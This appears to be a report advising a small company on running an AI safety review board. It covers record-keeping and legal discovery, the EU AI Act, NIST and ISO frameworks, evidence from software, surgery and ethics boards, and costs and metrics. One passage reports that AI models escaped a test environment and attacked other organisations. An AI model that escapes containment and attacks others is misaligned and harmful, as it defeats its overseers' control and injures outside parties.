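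Even simplified documentation for the booking company's tool that ranks job applicants would need to cover the full range of topics. The company's intake form, summary and decision record would cover the purpose, the tests, the safeguards and the human checks, but not how the supplier built and trained the model. The Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them information about what the models can and can't do, so the booking company should ask for that early and file it with the other documents.

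The Act also imposes a smaller duty that is easy to miss. If a tool falls within one of the Act's listed high-risk areas but the provider believes it isn't high-risk, the provider must document that assessment before release. A paragraph in the decision record might be enough, if a lawyer has reviewed it.

### ISO 42001 and the NIST framework

Neither of the two best-known templates is compulsory. OpenAI mentions both as influences on its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

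ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a whole management system: an AI policy, risk assessments, assessments of how each system affects people and society, internal audits and regular reviews by management. To get a certificate, a company has to buy the text and pay an auditor, which can be worthwhile when large customers ask for one. Otherwise the full system is a lot of work for six reviews a year, and the company could use just the impact assessment and the yearly management review.

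NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is free and suits a small company better. Its recommendations fall under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The "manage" section calls for companies to decide whether development or deployment should go ahead, document the residual risks to users, and assign clear responsibility for switching off a system that doesn't work as intended. The shop could go through the framework in an afternoon, mark the items its five documents already cover, and decide which gaps matter enough to fill.

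### Will the records end up in court?

Founders sometimes prefer to discuss risks by phone because they worry, correctly, that a written warning could turn up in a lawsuit. Under Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side can demand documents that are relevant, proportionate to the needs of the case and not legally privileged. If the booking assistant told a patient with chest pain to wait until Thursday, and the patient sued, the patient's lawyer would ask early for any decision record with a dissent about urgent messages.

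Such documents can expose a company to large damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a Pinto that caught fire after a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the court found enough evidence that managers knew this, could have fixed it cheaply and went ahead anyway. The jury had originally awarded $125 million in punitive damages, but the trial judge reduced the amount.

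Copying a lawyer into every email doesn't automatically make a safety board's records privileged. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court explained that privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer, but not the underlying facts. A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but a safety board's records are routine business and would exist anyway. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, partly because the bank would have commissioned a similar report without any litigation.

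Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, if the company fixes the assistant after an accident, a plaintiff can't use the fix to prove that the company was negligent. But the rule doesn't cover a warning given before the accident.

The fear of keeping formal records is reasonable, but avoiding them doesn't get rid of the warnings. Months before OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and attacked other organisations, two employees emailed top executives to raise the alarm, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. That exchange became public without a lawsuit. Engineers will write down their worries somewhere, and a chat message that reads "this is going to kill someone", with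 no reply, is much worse for the company than a decision record with a dissent, an answer and a fix.

Missing records can also count against a company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had been linked to three deaths. The board minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, even though managers had received worrying test results. The Delaware Supreme Court treated this gap as support for the claim that the directors had made no real effort to oversee safety, and let the case proceed. Many American start-ups are Delaware companies, and for one whose main product talks to patients, patient safety is the obvious equivalent of food safety.

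In the EU, Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they follow the data protection principles, so an undocumented review may do very little to satisfy a regulator. The new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after December 9, 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

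Deleting records is the worst option. Once a US company expects a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge can use Rule 37 to tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the company, or even decide the case against it.

Good records can help a company defend itself under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026. The law protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, as long as the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. The protection covers only claims under that law, so it wouldn't stop an injured patient from suing.

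On balance the records are worth keeping, mainly because they do the most damage to companies that knew about a danger and did nothing. Other companies can reduce the risk from their records by writing carefully. Members should record what they saw ("the assistant told 3 of 50 customers that the shop had paid when it hadn't") and leave out guesses about the law ("this is negligent"). Every warning should get an answer, even if the answer is that the board disagrees. A founder who wants advice on legal liability should get it in a separate conversation with a lawyer.

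### Who may read the records, and for how long?

Every employee should be able to read the charter, the decision records and the log. Anthropic gives its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. That's a better default for a small company than OpenAI's approach, which requires employees to request a summary, because people rarely ask for a document they don't know exists.

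Some details should be visible to fewer people. If the fraud investigator has worked out how to cheat the refund assistant, the method should go in an annex that only the board, the directors and the engineers fixing the flaw can open. Reports about a colleague's conduct should stay out of the shared files. When Anthropic redacts something from a public report, it says so and tries to give a brief reason. The shop can do the same with a line such as "two attack methods removed".

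The directors and the outside board member should see the full record. Customers don't need all of it, but a clinic could reasonably ask for the decision, the conditions and the events that would end the approval, since the clinic itself may turn off the confirmations.

US research ethics boards must keep their records for at least three years after the research ends, as Relias Media reports, and let federal officials inspect and copy them. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, and the Product Liability Directive generally lets people bring claims for ten years. A small company could keep its forms, summaries, decision records and log, which take up almost no space, for ten years after it switches a feature off. It would then not have to work out which period applies.

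The GDPR doesn't allow a company to keep personal data for longer than it needs, so the shop should delete the raw customer conversations behind the tests on a fixed schedule, perhaps after six months, and keep only the counts and a few examples with the names and order numbers removed. A company must keep the automatic logs of a high-risk system for at least six months. If a customer threatens to sue, the shop should stop deleting relevant records that same day, so somebody has to know how to turn the schedule off.

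## Is there evidence that such a board prevents harm, and what does it cost?

No published study appears to have measured whether a safety board in a small company prevents harm. Researchers have interviewed people about similar boards in larger organisations and surveyed start-ups about their ethics policies. Better measurements come from surgery and ordinary software, but neither is much like reviewing an AI feature.

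### Studies of AI review boards

The closest study is *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024), based on interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight reported a board that reviewed algorithms, mostly in health and finance, and five of those boards could decide whether an algorithm went ahead.

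None of the interviewees could say what level of performance would count as success. Some boards counted reviews and approvals. One counted the problems it caught before release, and another took the lack of public failures as a good sign. Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective approaches, but they base this on interviews with 17 people, and nobody compared the harm with and without a board. Only one interviewee thought a board was unpromising, and gave the organisation's small size as the reason.

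The wider research has the same gap. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. They found that review boards are still rare and often lack clear authority or resources, and they consider how a start-up should organise this work an open question. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), which summarises nine earlier reviews, lists ethics review boards among the practices that experts increasingly agree on, but calls for research into whether those practices work.

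### What start-ups report

*Ethical AI development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) reports a survey of AI start-ups in early 2021 that received 225 responses. The firms had 36 employees on average. Of the 160 firms analysed, 58% had a set of ethical AI principles. Because of those principles, 23% had turned down business, 21% had stopped using some of their training data and 7% had dismissed an employee.

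So principles sometimes cost a start-up money, which suggests that at least some of them affect what firms do. But only 6% of the firms contacted replied, and those that care about ethics were probably more likely to reply. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and it measured what the firms gave up, not whether anyone was safer as a result.

Newer surveys have the same limit. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in AI development roles about their views, knowledge and practices. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 people in product roles. About 80% of them had taken at least one step towards using generative AI responsibly, most often protecting private data, but only 14% had deliberately tried to make a system misbehave.

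### Does extra approval make software safer?

There is more evidence on ordinary software, and it doesn't favour review boards. *State of DevOps 2019*, a report by Google's DORA research programme, found that people were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software at companies where an outside board or a senior manager had to approve significant changes. The report found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Formal approval may even cause more failures, because teams that wait longer for approval release changes in bigger, riskier batches.

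DORA's *Streamlining change approval* still recommends that developers check each other's changes and that automated tests catch faults early. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* also found that the companies best at managing changes had approval processes that were less rigid and much less manual. These are surveys, so the cause could run the other way. A company may add approvals because its software keeps breaking.

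The comparison with an AI feature is weakest in how it defines failure. A failed change usually breaks the service or needs an urgent fix, but the booking assistant could harm a patient with chest pain by telling them to wait until Thursday, even while the software runs normally. A safety board also reviews only about six of the booking company's forty features a year. DORA still recommends consulting a board when a company has to choose between launching sooner and taking less risk.

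The finding about batches does carry over. A team facing a 15-day review will be tempted to put four changes into one request, which makes each harder to check. Sending small changes to a single reviewer reduces that temptation. This may matter more as AI speeds up coding. Google's *State of AI-assisted software development* (2025) warns that gains in one part of a company often get lost in "downstream chaos", and a slow review is an obvious place for that to happen.

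DORA also found that people who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be among the top performers, so a one-page explanation of the process may help more than another reviewer.

### Surgical checklists

In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported on a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world. The surgical team stops at three points to confirm things like the patient's identity and the planned operation. After the hospitals introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications fell from 11% to 7%.

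In 2014, Urbach and colleagues studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted the checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and some staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Neither study had a control group, so it's hard to know which result to trust more.

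An operating team uses the checklist to check its own work, in a few minutes, for operations that surgeons have done thousands of times. An AI feature is often new, and its worst fault may not be on any list. The comparison works better for the routine parts of a review, such as the eight questions and the saved tests. Even for those, the results in Ontario suggest that a company can adopt the same procedure as a successful one and benefit much less.

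### Research ethics boards

A research ethics board is more like a safety board, because it judges a proposal before anyone can be hurt. In 2006, Green and colleagues reported sending one low-risk study to 43 American clinics for approval. One clinic exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

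Abbott and Grady reviewed the research on American ethics boards in 2011. They found plenty of evidence that boards differ, but hardly any on whether they protect the people in the studies they oversee. That is discouraging, given that these boards have existed for decades and have legal authority.

A small company has only one board, so it avoids most of the duplication, but the same three people could still judge similar cases differently from one month to the next. The booking company could check for this once a year by giving its board an old case with the details changed. Ethics boards also mostly review plans, and Hadley and colleagues heard that they aren't designed for the long-term monitoring that AI needs.

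### Is the board just for show?

A safety board could be an example of the "symbolic compliance" that Deng and colleagues warn about, where a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator without changing what it does. They cite research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by creating procedures that courts accepted as evidence of care, even when little had changed in practice.

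People inside a company can usually tell whether its safety board is doing anything. If the board has done ten full reviews and never asked for another test, added a condition or paused a feature, it probably isn't doing much. A board also works better when engineers find its reviews useful. At the start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied, developers rated formal risk management as a lot of effort for little benefit, because they thought it served auditors. They were much keener on keeping logs, which the law also required, because logs helped them trace customers' errors. A board that gives engineers ten failed conversations to fix will get more cooperation than one that asks them to fill in a form.

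### Does it let builders stop feeling responsible?

Schuett and colleagues think other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board, which is worst when the board itself can do only a quick check. One product manager told Smith and colleagues, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". People who made this assumption usually worked at larger, more specialised organisations. Staff at a company of twelve can't easily assume that another department has dealt with the problem, unless the company creates a safety board.

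The best remedy is probably to make the team think about harms before the board does. The product manager should list the likely harms before seeing the board's list, and the board should send back any request that leaves this blank. If the board keeps finding harms that the team should have spotted, the founder should raise it with the team. This seems sensible, but nobody has shown that it works.

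### Can a start-up afford the delay?

A small company sometimes can't afford the delay. Impink (2024) points out that ethical choices such as turning down business are costly and that start-ups have no spare resources. Seven of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed said others saw this kind of governance as losing money because it slowed development. If a company has four months of cash left, a 15-day review uses up about a sixth of that time.

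However, most features never go to the full board, and the team can work on something else while it waits. At one financial company, low-risk approvals were almost instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month, while one person in health described a process of more than a year. A small company should keep its reviews near the short end of that range. If even a three-week wait would put it out of business, the board can first review a narrower version, such as an assistant that only answers questions about opening hours and doesn't advise patients.

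### Won't the founder override it when it matters?

A determined founder will overrule the board, even if it means giving written reasons. But a board is still useful to founders who want to be careful and are under pressure not to be. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, people who reported that their leaders were committed to responsible AI had 1.9 to 4.4 times the odds of taking each of eight precautions. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the board depends on the founder's support from the start. Most faults won't lead to a conflict between the board and the founder. If a tester shows that the assistant misses urgent messages in Polish, the founder will normally want someone to fix it.

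### What would it cost?

Suppose the booking company has one full review every two months and one single-member review every month. The earlier estimate of 54 hours a year covered only the board's time on full reviews. The other figures here are assumptions that a company can replace with its own.

| Work | Times a year | People and hours each time | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 6 | 3 people, 3 hours each | 54 |
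| Reviews by one member | 12 | 1 person, 1.5 hours | 18 |
| Testing for full reviews | 6 | 1 person, 25 hours | 150 |
| Preparing requests and records | 6 | 2 people, 3 hours each | 36 |
| Checking the live assistant | 50 | 1 person, 1.5 hours | 75 |
| Filling in and reading intake forms | 40 | 2 people, 7 minutes in total | 5 |
| Total | | | 338 |

That is about 28 hours a month. Of the yearly total, the outside nurse works 18 hours at $200 an hour, and staff work the other 320. If staff time costs $100 an hour, the total is $35,600 a year. The board's meetings and reading are a small part of this. Testing takes up almost half, and a careful company would do some of it without a board.

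The delay also costs money. If each of the six features would bring in $6,000 a month, waiting 15 working days costs nearly $4,300 per feature, or about $25,700 for all six. That brings the total to about $61,000 a year. This estimate is probably too high, because testing would take up some of those 15 days anyway.

If a serious incident would cost the company $600,000 in lost customers and legal fees, the board would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of one by about ten percentage points, for example from 15% to 5%. That is a large reduction, and a company whose features can do little damage shouldn't expect to achieve it. But this calculation counts only the company's losses, and the patient bears most of the harm.

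### What to count

The log already contains most of what a company needs to see how its board is doing.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decision, typical and longest | Whether reviews are holding up releases | Members who approve without reading are very fast |
| Reviews that changed the feature | Whether the board adds anything | Members may add pointless conditions to look useful |
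| Pauses, and how each one ended | Whether pauses lead to fixes | Having none could mean safe features or timid members |
| Overrides and bypasses of the release lock | Whether the company respects a pause | There is nothing to override if the board never says no |
| Incidents in reviewed and unreviewed features | Which risks the board or the triggers missed | Reviewed features are riskier, and people watch them more closely |

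DORA also suggests measuring how long changes wait for approval and how confident people are that they know the steps to get it. A small company can easily ask its staff about both.

### Why the counts will rarely prove anything

Comparing the incident rates of reviewed and unreviewed features will usually make the board look bad, because the board picks dangerous features to review. If one of the six reviewed features and one of the 34 others each caused an incident in a year, the rates would be 17% and 3%.

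Comparing the company before and after it set up the board would be fairer, but a small company releases far too few risky features for the comparison to be reliable. For example, a company might release 18 risky features over three years, each with a 10% chance of causing a serious incident without a board and a 5% chance with a good one. The chance of no incidents at all would then be about 15% (0.9¹⁸) with a useless board and about 40% (0.95¹⁸) with a good one. A clean record is therefore only weak evidence that the board works, and even a company with a good board will probably have at least one incident.

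A researcher would need about 435 risky features with a board and 435 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. At six a year, the booking company would need 145 years to reach that total. Many companies could answer the question together by pooling their records. Deng and colleagues want companies to share what they learn from failures, even with competitors.

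In the meantime, a company can learn more by examining each incident than by counting incidents. It can ask whether the board foresaw the harm and, if so, why the safeguard failed.

Twice a year, the company can also have the tester hide a serious fault in a copy of a feature that no patient can reach, and see whether the board finds it. Finding a few of these faults wouldn't prove much about the board. But a board that caught 84% of problems, as in the earlier example, would miss three in a row only about 0.4% of the time, so three straight misses would suggest that the real rate is lower. If the board does miss three in a row, the company should change how it reviews features before it releases another one.
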